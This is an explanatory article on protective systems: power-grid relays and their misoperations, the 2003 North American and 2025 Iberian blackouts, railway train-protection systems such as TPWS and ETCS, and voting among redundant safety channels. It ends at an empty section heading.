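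Power transformers are harder to protect this way. Their two sides carry different currents, so the relay has to scale the readings before comparing them. Many transformers also have a tap changer, a switch that adjusts the ratio between the two sides while the transformer is running, and each adjustment makes the scaling slightly wrong. When an operator energises a transformer, current can surge into one side with nothing leaving the other, just as in an internal fault. This surge contains strong harmonics (currents at multiples of the grid frequency), so many relays do not trip when they detect them.

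### Dependability and security

Protection engineers call a relay dependable if it does not fail on demand, and secure if it makes no spurious trips.

Another of the SEL talks, given with the energy company MATEP, shows how a feature that adds security can reduce dependability. A fault developed inside the tap changer of a MATEP transformer. The relay recorded a difference current from the start, and this current later rose above the minimum needed for a trip. But the currents also contained strong harmonics, so the harmonic blocking, which is meant to prevent trips during energising surges, delayed the trip. By the time the transformer was disconnected, arcing had damaged the contacts and cables and carbonised the oil.

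The engineers replayed the recording into a relay with a more sensitive method, which compares only the imbalance between the three phases. Ordinary load hardly affects this imbalance. The relay operated four cycles (about 0.07 seconds) sooner, even though the method includes a deliberate two-cycle delay to prevent false trips during severe faults elsewhere.

On important lines, utilities often install two complete relays and let either one trip the breaker. This favours dependability, which makes sense when the grid is healthy, because planners design it to keep working after the loss of any single line and an unnecessary trip usually does little harm. When the grid is already under strain, the same trip shifts power onto lines that may not have the capacity to carry it.

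The harm from a spurious trip depends on the state of the rest of the system. A reactor that trips unnecessarily is in its safe state, provided that cooling continues. A disconnected power line is itself safe, but losing it can make the grid less safe.

### How often relays get it wrong

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada, collects reports of misoperations. A misoperation occurs when a protection system fails to operate, operates late, or operates when no operation was needed. The misoperation rate is misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations (ReliabilityFirst, *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment*, 2025). The counts below are from NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), and the rates are calculated from them.

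| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

NERC published a newer edition in June 2026, but the American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of it does not give a misoperation rate. WECC, the regional body for the western grid, reported 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations (4.3 per cent) for the last quarter of 2025 in its *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*.

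The grid's misoperation rate of 5.6 per cent, or about one in 18, is not directly comparable with the 3 to 5 failures in 100,000 demands implied by the reactor risk studies. Unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of grid misoperation, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, and the reactor figure leaves them out. The grid's rate also depends on the weather, because a stormy year adds thousands of correct operations to the total. In the north-east, the rate rose to 12.3 per cent in 2024 partly because there were fewer operations, and partly because of flooding and repeated misoperations of the same equipment.

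Late trips are much rarer than unnecessary ones. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q3 2025* counted three in one quarter and ranked them as more severe, because the fault stays on the grid until more distant relays clear it. NERC found a misoperation of some kind in 34 of the 60 transmission events in 2024 that were serious enough to meet its reporting criteria.

The most common causes are incorrect settings and failures of the relays themselves. In ReliabilityFirst's region, which includes parts of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic, incorrect settings are the largest cause and have been increasing since 2023. Incorrect settings also caused all three of the late trips in the West.

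Engineers calculate relay settings from a model of the network, long before a fault occurs. A new line or power station changes the currents that a relay will measure, so a setting that was right when entered can become wrong even though the relay still works properly. A protection scheme can also contain errors from the start. MRO, the regional body for the upper Midwest and parts of Canada, found that tight construction schedules can leave too little time to test a scheme before it goes into service.

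## When many protective disconnections add up to a blackout

A relay protects one piece of equipment, but disconnecting that equipment moves its load onto other equipment. Suppose three identical lines run side by side and carry 800 MW each, and the relays trip any line that carries more than 1,100 MW. If one line trips, the other two must carry 1,200 MW each, so they trip too. The region at the far end loses power even though every relay operated as set and no line overheated.

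Spare capacity normally keeps protective disconnections from adding up to a blackout, but in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, the grid had lost much of its margin before the worst disconnections began.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

*August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how the failure spread. From 15:05, several 345 kV lines in north-east Ohio touched trees that had grown too close to them. The contacts caused real short circuits, so disconnecting the lines was correct. But the remaining lines then had to carry more current, and the voltage around Cleveland fell.

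At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line, the last 345 kV path into northern Ohio from the south-east, tripped although it had no fault. It was carrying more than its emergency rating at a depressed voltage. Both conditions lowered the impedance measured by its distance relay until it fell inside zone 3, the slow backup zone.

The relay checked the timing of the voltage and current waves, but this did not prevent the trip. Besides the power that does useful work, a line carries reactive power, which flows back and forth as electric and magnetic fields build up and collapse. A large reactive flow shifts the current wave relative to the voltage wave, as a short circuit does. The reactive flow on Sammis–Star was almost ten times higher than earlier in the day.

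| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star trips on zone 3 |
| 16:08:59 | A second 345 kV line into northern Ohio trips |
| 16:09:06 | A third trips on zone 3, with the voltage at 80% of normal |
| 16:10:36 to 16:10:38 | Lines across Michigan trip and cut Detroit off from the west |
| 16:10:38.6 | Cleveland loses its last 345 kV line to the east |
| 16:10:39 | The flow from Ontario into Michigan peaks at 3,700 MW, up from about 300 MW |
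| By 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants have shut down |

At 16:10:39, power surged toward Detroit and Cleveland by the only route left, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. Relays between Pennsylvania and New York responded as they would to a fault and tripped those lines too. The outage area had about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003).

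Some of the same disconnections stopped the blackout from spreading. Once the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, the areas to the south and west were mostly unaffected. Inside the separated region, most of New England and the Canadian Maritime provinces kept power because they had enough generation to supply their own customers.

In the five minutes after the Sammis–Star line tripped, zone 3 relays, and some zone 2 relays with similar settings, tripped another thirteen important lines. Some of the zone 2 relays in Michigan reached more than 200 per cent beyond their own lines and had no deliberate delay. The Task Force called these relays the "common mode of failure" that accelerated the spread, because the same kind of setting disconnected one line after another.

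The relays disconnected overloaded lines as quickly as if they had short-circuited. An overloaded line heats up slowly, and the Task Force estimated that these lines might have lasted 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something. One line in the area had already lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating. The grid stayed stable between trips until 16:10:38, so a slower decline might have given operators time to disconnect some customers by hand. Nobody can know how long the lines would have lasted, because that depends on wind, temperature and ground clearance. The Task Force concluded that the relays greatly expanded the blackout but did not cause it.

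Many regions had already stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kV and above. NERC later wrote a relay loadability standard, PRC-023, which federal regulators approved in 2010. Its basic rule is that a relay on a major line must not trip at 150 per cent of the current the line can carry for about four hours, even if the voltage falls to 85 per cent of normal. If a line can carry 2,000 amperes for four hours, for example, its relay must not trip at 3,000 amperes.

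Compliance with reliability standards had been voluntary, but the Task Force's final report called for mandatory standards with government oversight (ACHR News, 2004). Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and the first enforceable standards took effect in 2007.

### Load shedding

Grids also have an automatic protective action that serves the whole system. Because all the generators on a grid turn in step, frequency is nearly the same everywhere. It falls when customers draw more power than the power stations supply, because the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning rotors. At first, the frequency falls at roughly this rate:

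rate of fall = D × f / (2H)

Here D is the shortfall as a share of the generators' total capacity, f is the normal frequency, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotors could supply full output. With a 10 per cent shortfall, a 50 Hz grid and H of 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.1 × 50 / 8, or about 0.6 Hz per second. At that rate, the grid would reach 47.5 Hz in about four seconds. Many generators disconnect at around that frequency to avoid damage, which makes the shortfall larger.

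Under-frequency load shedding disconnects blocks of customers before this happens. Substation relays trip at set frequencies, cutting off more customers at each step until demand matches supply. In continental Europe, the compulsory steps disconnect about 5 per cent of demand at 49 Hz and a total of about 45 per cent by 48 Hz. On North America's 60 Hz grids, the first step is usually between 59.5 and 59.3 Hz. Spain first disconnects the pumps at its hydroelectric storage plants, at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz, because stopping them harms nobody.

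These relays do not need to communicate with each other, because the frequency at any substation, unlike the voltage and current on a single line, indicates whether the whole grid is short of power.

Load shedding has to disconnect enough customers to work. Around Cleveland in 2003 it disconnected about 1,750 MW of demand between 16:10:39 and 16:10:50, but the frequency kept falling because local generation covered too little of the remaining demand. It also could not have acted earlier, because the frequency stayed close to normal while Ohio was still connected to the rest of the eastern grid. The loss of Sammis–Star raised it by just 0.02 Hz. According to the Task Force's modelling, a scheme that responded to low voltage, which north-east Ohio did not have, might have disconnected enough customers by 16:09:06 to relieve the overloaded lines.

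### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began with high voltage. It cut off power to about 55 million people (Bialek, 2026). On 20 March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the final report of its panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators. The accompanying briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls the event the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

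A lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power, which raises the voltage. Other equipment has to absorb that power to bring the voltage down. Large conventional generators can vary how much they absorb. Operators can also switch in shunt reactors, which are large coils unrelated to nuclear reactors.

Under the Spanish rules of the time, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that cut its output therefore absorbed less reactive power, and one that disconnected absorbed none. The voltage then rose, bringing other plants closer to the level at which their own overvoltage protection would disconnect them.

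In the half-hour before the collapse, power twice began to oscillate between parts of the European grid. Operators calmed the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), a summary of the final report, describes what happened next.

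| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Trips near Badajoz disconnect 727 MW of solar generation |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Trips in several provinces disconnect 928 MW of wind and solar |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
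| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the system collapses |

The collapse came 27 seconds after the first large trip. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, reports that only 3.2 seconds passed between the first Badajoz trip and the loss of synchronism. European incident rules count high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. The overvoltage in Spain did not count because voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for only 16 seconds, according to a chapter of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

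Operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they could not use it in time. About 58 per cent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators had to connect the rest by hand. The control room had also called for an additional gas-fired plant, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

### Which disconnections broke the rules

Under a 2020 Spanish order, a power plant on the 400 kV grid must stay connected for at least 60 minutes at 440 kV and during short peaks of up to 480 kV. For some older plants, the limit was 435 kV. These are minimum requirements, and owners may set their protection to disconnect at higher voltages if the equipment can tolerate them.

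The panel found that some owners had set their overvoltage protection below the required values. Some plants also tripped with no delay to let a brief peak pass. At least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026).

The Granada trip is the clearest case. The voltage on the 400 kV side of the transformer was below 418 kV, well within limits, but protection on the 220 kV side tripped. Red Eléctrica inferred that the transformer's tap changer was still set for the low voltages earlier in the day. If so, the voltage on the plant's side really was too high, and the relay was responding to a problem that the plant's own equipment had created.

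The evidence on the Badajoz trips is weaker. Red Eléctrica reported that the grid voltage there was within limits, but the panel's earlier factual report gave 435.4 kV for the first trip, just above the 435 kV limit. According to Modern Power Systems (2025), the panel cautioned that the loss of generation may already have affected this reading. A passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April'* (2026) explains that the panel could not establish a cause for most of the trips because the plant owners had no fault recordings. The number of improper trips could therefore be higher than ten.

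Even correct settings would have left little room for the voltage to rise before plants disconnected. Spain let its grid run at up to 435 kV, a level at which some plants could already legally disconnect. The normal upper limit elsewhere in continental Europe is 420 kV. Rooftop solar systems added to the problem. Data from two manufacturers showed that their inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, tripped as the voltage rose. Grid operators could not see or control most of these systems.

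### Whether load shedding helped

Load shedding worked as designed in both countries but did not stop the collapse. ENTSO-E attributes this to overvoltage, and its diagram of causes includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by both generators and customers' equipment.

Red Eléctrica states that load shedding pushed the voltage higher. The shedding disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at 49.5 Hz, another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz, and large industrial customers at 49 Hz. Each step reduced the power shortfall but also took load off the lines, which raised the voltage and helped spread the overvoltage from the south of the country to the north.

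The operator had a stake in the investigation's outcome, but the physics supports its claim on this point. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), makes the same general observation about grids with poor voltage control. Still, the blackout would probably have happened without load shedding, because by the time it started, the first plants to trip had already disconnected about 2,000 MW and the peninsula's grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe's.

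An automatic control made the shortage worse. The direct-current link to France was in a mode that held its power constant, so it kept exporting 1,000 MW while customers in Spain were losing supply.

### The dispute over responsibility

In findings published on 17 June 2025, the Spanish government identified too little voltage-control capacity, planning failures and premature disconnections (Giorgi, 2025, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*). The investigation blamed both conventional power plants and the grid operator (Carbon Brief, 2025).

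Red Eléctrica published its own report the next day. It argued that it had scheduled enough conventional plants to control the voltage if they followed the rules. Several did not absorb as much reactive power as they should have, and other plants disconnected when they should have stayed on. The company compared the event to the loss of up to twelve elements, while grids normally have to withstand the loss of one. This makes the blackout look less likely than it was, because the rising voltage linked many of the disconnections.

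The electricity companies' association, Aelec, argued that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, was responsible for ensuring enough voltage control and had failed to do so, according to the Energy Institute. An EPRI study paid for by two of these companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, found that fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025. One had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. EPRI also counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and questioned whether operators could follow the effect of so many changes.

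ENTSO-E's panel did not assign liability, but its findings support parts of both cases. Several large conventional generators reached the required level of reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond or penalise them for falling short. The operator relied on manual switching that was too slow, and its planning left little margin if plants did not perform as required.

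Maturana and Blackburn (2026) also describe a political argument about renewable energy and Spain's planned closure of its nuclear plants. One claim was that the grid had too little inertia because solar plants have no heavy rotors. The panel's simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much higher inertia, according to a passage quoted in the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Renewable plants did contribute to the voltage rise, but mainly because of how the rules had them operate and because some disconnected too early.

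The panel recommended that renewable plants adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that Spain keep to the European limit of 420 kV. It also wants grid operators to check plants' protection settings and investigate every unexpected trip in normal operation, before the same fault contributes to a larger failure. The panel says defence plans should respond to fast voltage changes as well as low frequency, and load shedding should avoid disconnecting areas that are supplying solar power to the grid. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone carries them out.

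## How a train is stopped without its driver

A grid breaker needs battery current to open. A train's brakes work the other way round, because they need air pressure to stay off.

### The air brake

A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train. On most European railways, a compressor on the locomotive keeps it at about 5 bar. Every vehicle has its own air tank and a valve that compares the pressure in the tank with the pressure in the pipe. While the pipe is at full pressure, the valve keeps the tank charged and the brakes off. When the pressure in the pipe falls, the valve lets air from the tank into a cylinder, which presses the brake pads or blocks against the discs or wheels.

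The driver brakes by letting air out of the brake pipe. A burst hose also lets the air out and applies the brakes. If a coupling breaks, the hoses part and both halves of the train stop. The American inventor George Westinghouse introduced this design in 1872. In his earlier version, air went straight from the locomotive to the brake cylinders, so a broken hose left the train without brakes. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes in 1893.

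The design also lets a protection system stop a train simply by letting the air out of the pipe. On older London Underground lines, a mechanical arm beside the track stands up when a signal is red. It strikes a lever called a tripcock on any train that passes, which lets out the air and applies the brakes. According to *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a review by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, these devices comprehensively reduced the risk from trains that pass red signals on the Underground.

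### Stopping distance

Main-line trains are faster and heavier than Underground trains, and a device at the signal itself often acts too late. The distance a train needs to stop is:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay before the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration. At 200 km/h, v is 55.6 m/s, so each second of delay adds about 56 metres. With a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the second term is 55.6² ÷ 1.4, or about 2.2 km. At 100 km/h the second term is only 550 metres, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

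### A warning the driver can cancel

British Railways introduced the Automatic Warning System (AWS) in the 1950s. Magnets between the rails, usually about 180 metres before a signal, send one of two indications to the train. If the signal is green, a bell rings in the cab. If it is yellow or red, a horn sounds, and the driver must press a button within 2 seconds on a high-speed train or 2.7 seconds on a slower one. Otherwise the emergency brake stops the train. Pressing the button silences the horn and changes a round indicator from black to yellow and black, to remind the driver of the warning. The response times come from the Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), a draft by a British industry committee.

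The equipment on the train has a timer but does not measure speed or distance. It detects that a driver has pressed the button, but not whether the driver has started to brake. The horn is the same for a yellow signal as for a red one, so a driver on a busy route cancels it many times a day. Before the collision at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, the driver of the commuter train had cancelled three warnings, according to *Ladbroke Grove, SPADs, and the birth of the TPWS* by the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the British rail industry's safety body. A SPAD, or signal passed at danger, is a train passing a red signal without permission.

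### A brake demand at a signal

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which Britain installed mostly between 2000 and 2003, applies the brakes even if the driver has cancelled the warning. It uses pairs of radio transmitters between the rails and a receiver under the train. At a signal, the two transmitters are next to each other and transmit whenever the signal is red. The first arms the receiver and the second triggers the brakes, whatever the train's speed.

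By then the train is already passing the signal. The standard design assumes an overlap of 180 metres between the signal and the first place where the train could hit another train, and braking at 12 per cent of gravity, or 1.18 m/s². Ignoring any delay, the stopping formula gives 74 km/h as the highest speed at which a train can pass the signal and still stop within the overlap.

For faster trains, there is a second pair of transmitters further back, normally 15 to 450 metres before the signal and 6 to 36 metres apart. The first starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the time is up, the brakes go on. With transmitters 18 metres apart and a one-second timer, for example, the limit is 18 metres per second, or 65 km/h. Freight trains have a longer timer, which lowers their limit by a fifth.

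With both pairs, the standard layout works up to about 75 mph (121 km/h). A train at that speed needs about 480 metres to stop, and it has 630 metres when the transmitters are at their furthest normal position. Many trains on fast routes have weaker brakes. A train that brakes at 9 per cent of gravity needs about 637 metres from the same speed, not counting any delay, so it can't stop in time. The Train Protection Strategy Group studied redesigning existing signals for such trains and estimated the benefits at about a tenth of the cost. About 100 of the riskiest sites have an extra pair of transmitters, typically 750 metres out, which raises the limit to about 105 mph (169 km/h).

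TPWS also guards buffer stops and some sharp speed restrictions. At a restriction it brakes trains travelling about 50 per cent or more above the posted speed, a threshold low enough to keep a train from overturning but too high to enforce the limit. It still braked trains at speed restrictions an average of 59 times a month in 2004 and 2005. Many of these interventions were spurious, and the industry worried that they made drivers more likely to reset the system and carry on after a genuine one. By 2014 the average had fallen to 36 a month, which the Group attributed to drivers learning where the sensitive sites were.

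The track equipment is not fail-safe, because a transmitter without power cannot stop a train. Designers compensated with monitoring that detects a dead transmitter and keeps the previous signal from showing a clear aspect. The monitoring does not help if a transmitter is powered but out of position, or if it fails after the train has passed the previous signal. ORR also warns that on trains with older equipment, a damaged aerial can leave TPWS inactive during a journey without alerting the driver.

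### Continuous supervision

Automatic train protection (ATP) continuously supervises a train's speed. The European standard for ATP is the European Train Control System (ETCS). Transponders in the track or a radio link send the train its movement authority (how far it may go), speed limits and gradients. The on-board computer measures the train's position and speed and calculates the distance needed to stop.

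The calculation begins at the stopping point and works backwards. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) describes a curve that gives, for each distance from that point, the highest speed from which the emergency brakes can still stop the train. The deceleration behind this curve is deliberately pessimistic:

a_safe = a_nominal × K_dry × K_wet − effect of a downhill slope

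The nominal value is the deceleration the train achieves with all its brakes working. K_dry allows for brakes that perform worse than average on dry rails. The company that runs the track decides how cautious this factor must be, and in the Agency's high-speed example only one emergency stop in a billion may fall short of the reduced value. K_wet allows for reduced grip. If the nominal value is 1.0 m/s², K_dry is 0.81, K_wet is 0.893 and a 1 per cent downhill slope reduces deceleration by 0.10 m/s², the result is 0.62 m/s². A train at 300 km/h then needs about 5.6 km to stop, compared with 3.5 km at the nominal rate.

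The computer places a series of limits before this curve and recalculates them several times a second.

| Limit, in the order the train reaches it | What happens |
|---|---|
| Indication | The display invites the driver to start braking |
| Permitted speed | The driver is now too fast, and the display becomes more prominent |
| Warning | An alarm sounds |
| Service brake intervention (optional) | The computer applies the normal brakes in full |
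| Emergency brake intervention | The computer applies the emergency brakes |

Passenger trains have 9 seconds between the indication and permitted-speed limits. If the service brake step is not in use, another 4 seconds pass before the emergency brakes come on. To set the emergency brake limit, the computer assumes that the train is going slightly faster than its instruments show and that any acceleration continues until the brakes take hold. The European Railway Agency describes this limit as the point where ETCS will "bypass the human in charge". Its *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) has the same set of limits for the newer version 4.0.0 of the specification.

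The Agency's worked examples give the distances for four trains on a 1 per cent downhill slope. The last column is calculated by subtracting the distance the train covers during the driver's two time allowances.

| Train | Speed | Indication to stopping point | Emergency brake command to stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed | 300 km/h | 7,513 m | 6,430 m |
| Three-coach passenger | 160 km/h | 2,107 m | 1,529 m |
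| Freight, faster-acting brakes | 160 km/h | 2,961 m | 2,103 m |
| Freight, slower-acting brakes | 100 km/h | 2,189 m | 1,531 m |

The slower freight train needs about as much distance to stop from 100 km/h as the passenger train does from 160 km/h. A lineside warning signal is in the same place for every train, so trains with weak brakes have to run more slowly. ETCS sets the braking point for each train, so each can keep to the line's speed for as long as its own brakes allow.

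Larger margins make a collision less likely but force trains to run further apart, so the line can carry fewer trains. Track managers can therefore reduce the wet-rail allowance on lines where the rails grip better than the standard assumes. Reactors have the same trade-off between setpoint and operating margin.

The curve also depends on accurate information about the train. Braking data for a fixed set of coaches can be stored in advance. For a freight train that changes from one trip to the next, the driver or other staff enter a figure for its braking power before departure. According to ORR, the train brakes early and takes up more of the line's capacity if this figure is too low, and ETCS cannot ensure that the train stops in time if it is too high.

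### Positive Train Control

The United States required its own version of continuous supervision, Positive Train Control (PTC), by law in 2008. A month earlier, a commuter train had passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The law specifies what PTC must prevent:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
- trains entering a section of track where crews are at work
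- trains running through a switch (a set of points) left in the wrong position.

On most freight lines, a computer in the locomotive finds its position by satellite and compares it with a stored map of the track and its speed limits. Dispatch centres send it movement authorities by radio. The computer predicts the braking distance, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not slow down in time. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, uses transponders in the track on its main north-eastern route.

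By the end of 2020, PTC was working on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles (92,500 km) where the law required it, about two-fifths of the national network. These are mainly lines with regular passenger trains and busy freight lines that carry certain toxic chemicals. PTC does not prevent collisions with cars at level crossings, or derailments caused by a broken rail or axle. It also allows a train to approach another at low speed, when the driver must be able to stop within half the distance in view.

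### The effect of TPWS on risk

ORR estimates that Britain's limited system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), removed about 85 per cent of the risk from trains passing signals at danger on the main line. RSSB's *Train Protection Strategy* (2024) gives a reduction of 60 per cent, but that figure also covers overspeeding and buffer-stop collisions.

The Train Protection Strategy Group's paper reports that by June 2009 SPAD risk had fallen to 11.8 per cent of its March 2001 level. It credits TPWS, an industry campaign against SPADs, and the withdrawal of old coaches that protected passengers poorly in a crash. The *Risk assessment of the Chiltern train protection strategy*, which covers one British route, gives a similar fall of 90 per cent and also credits measures besides TPWS. If ORR's 85 per cent is right for TPWS alone, the other changes removed only about a fifth of the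 remaining risk.

The number of SPADs fell by less, from 674 in the year before Ladbroke Grove to 277 in the year to June 2009, and has hardly changed since, with 288 in the year to March 2024. Much of the benefit of TPWS comes after a train has passed the signal, when the system stops it before it reaches another train. RSSB's *Signals Passed at Danger* suggests that drivers are already close to the limit of human performance and that large further reductions will need technology such as ETCS. RSSB's *SPAD Risk Subgroup* attributes about 30 per cent of the remaining train accident risk to SPADs.

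The industry's risk model assumed that TPWS fails 2 per cent of the times it is needed. That is far more often than a reactor's trip system is thought to fail, but the railway figure also includes cases where drivers wrongly reset or isolate the system. The equipment is available about 99.98 per cent of the time, so people probably account for most of the 2 per cent.

The success of TPWS weakened the case for replacing it with ETCS. ORR (2021) concluded that so little SPAD risk remained that fitting ETCS purely for train protection was not "reasonably practicable", which is the test in British safety law. Railways therefore install ETCS mainly when old signalling wears out, and RSSB expects the change to take at least 30 years.

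### Overspeeding between sensors

TPWS covers about 40 per cent of the main-line network and checks speed only at particular points. Its transmitters at a signal are switched on only when the signal must show red, so they do not stop a train that has permission to proceed but is going too fast for the route ahead.

*Summary of learning* (2026), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), lists several such cases. In April 2022 a train took a diverging route with a lower speed limit at Spital Junction, near Peterborough, so fast that some of its wheels probably lifted off the rails. Its driver had expected to go straight on. In December 2025 another driver made a similar mistake near Hitchin and crossed a 25 mph (40 km/h) junction at 56 mph (90 km/h).

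RSSB's *Gain traction on overspeeding without runaway costs* reports that there is no comprehensive way to find out where and when trains exceed the speed limit, so nobody knows how common overspeeding is.

ETCS supervises speed throughout, but only against the limits it has received. In October 2017 a signalling computer on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, which already had ETCS, restarted without loading the temporary speed restrictions. Four trains ran without that data the next day, and one approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. ETCS did not brake the train because it had not received the lower limit.

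### Slippery rails

All of these systems rely on the grip between wheel and rail. A deceleration of 0.7 m/s² needs a coefficient of friction of at least 0.07. Dry rails provide several times that, but a film of crushed leaves can reduce it to 0.03 or less. At 0.03, the brakes can achieve at most about 0.29 m/s², and a train at 200 km/h needs 5.2 km to stop instead of 2.2 km. Braking harder does not help, because the wheels slide. Trains can drop sand on the rails to restore some grip.

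RSSB's strategy cites two collisions in which low grip contributed to a SPAD, at Salisbury in 2021 and at Talerddig in Wales in October 2024. The Talerddig collision was head-on, happened on a line with ETCS, and killed one passenger. ORR lists it among the year's most serious train accidents, but its 2025 review states that no SPAD has caused a death on the main line since the 1999 regulations came into force. That is hard to reconcile with Talerddig, because RSSB's definition of a SPAD includes a train that goes beyond its movement authority under ETCS.

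### Keeping a stopped train in place

A train stopped on a slope still needs brakes to hold it. On 5 July 2013 a driver in Quebec parked a train with 72 tank wagons of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied the air brakes on the locomotives but not those on the wagons, and left one engine running to maintain the air supply. He also set seven hand brakes, which work without air, but these were too few to hold the train by themselves.

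That night the running locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down. With no compressor working, the air slowly leaked out of the locomotives' brakes. The wagons' brakes did not come on, because their valves respond to a fairly quick drop in the pipe's pressure but not to a very slow one, since every long train leaks a little. A safety device on the locomotive could have applied the wagons' brakes when the power went off, but its wiring did not allow this.

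Shortly before one in the morning, the train began to roll. It ran about 11 km downhill, reached roughly 100 km/h and derailed in the centre of the town, where the oil caught fire and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators estimated that at least 17 hand brakes would have been needed to hold the train.

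## Voting among channels, and separating protection from control

The locomotives at Lac-Mégantic relied on one running engine for the air in their brakes, so shutting it down weakened the brakes on all of them. Channels in a protection system can share a weak point in the same way. Extra channels protect well against failures that affect one channel at a time, but much less against a cause that affects several at once.

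### How channels vote

Suppose a storage tank has a switch that closes the inlet valve when the liquid gets too high. The tank can overflow if the switch sticks, and production stops unnecessarily if the switch closes the valve by mistake.

A second switch solves only one of these problems. In one-out-of-two voting, either switch can close the valve, so one stuck switch doesn't prevent a shutdown, but two devices can stop production by mistake. In two-out-of-two voting, both switches must agree to close the valve, so one false signal doesn't stop production, but one stuck switch leaves the tank unprotected.

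With two-out-of-three voting, two switches can still close the valve if the third sticks, and they outvote it if it sends a false signal. Two-out-of-four voting also ignores one false signal, and it still works with two dead channels.

The two trip breakers in a Westinghouse reactor form a one-out-of-two arrangement, as do the duplicate relays on an important power line. The reactor's pressure sensors use two-out-of-four voting.

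In general, a system that needs k votes out of n can lose n − k channels and still trip, and it ignores k − 1 false signals. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give formulas for how often each arrangement trips by mistake. For two-out-of-three voting, the formula is:

spurious trips per hour = 6 × [(1 − β) × λs]² × R + β × λs

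Here λs is the rate at which one channel sends false signals, R is the average repair time, and β is the share of false signals that have a cause common to all the channels. The first term accounts for cases where a second channel sends a false signal before technicians have repaired the first. The table assumes one false signal per channel every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), repairs that take 8 hours, and a β of 5 per cent.

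| Voting | Dead channels it tolerates | False signals it ignores | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 0 | 0 | 11 years |
| One out of two | 1 | 0 | 6 years |
| Two out of two | 0 | 1 | About 225 years |
| Two out of three | 1 | 1 | About 225 years |
| Two out of four | 2 | 1 | About 225 years |

Without common causes, two-out-of-three voting would produce a spurious trip about once in 24,000 years. The 5 per cent common-cause share accounts for almost all the trips in the last three rows.

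Spurious trips reduce production. Lundteigen and Rausand note that they also strain equipment through shutdowns and start-ups, add the risk of an accident during start-up, and make people lose confidence in a system that gives too many false alarms.

A fourth channel also makes maintenance easier. While technicians bypass one of four channels, the other three can vote two out of three. With only three channels, bypassing one leaves two that must agree, so if either of them is dead, the plant can't trip. Technicians can avoid this by putting the channel under repair into its tripped state, but then one false signal from either of the others shuts the plant down.

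### Calculating the probability of failure on demand

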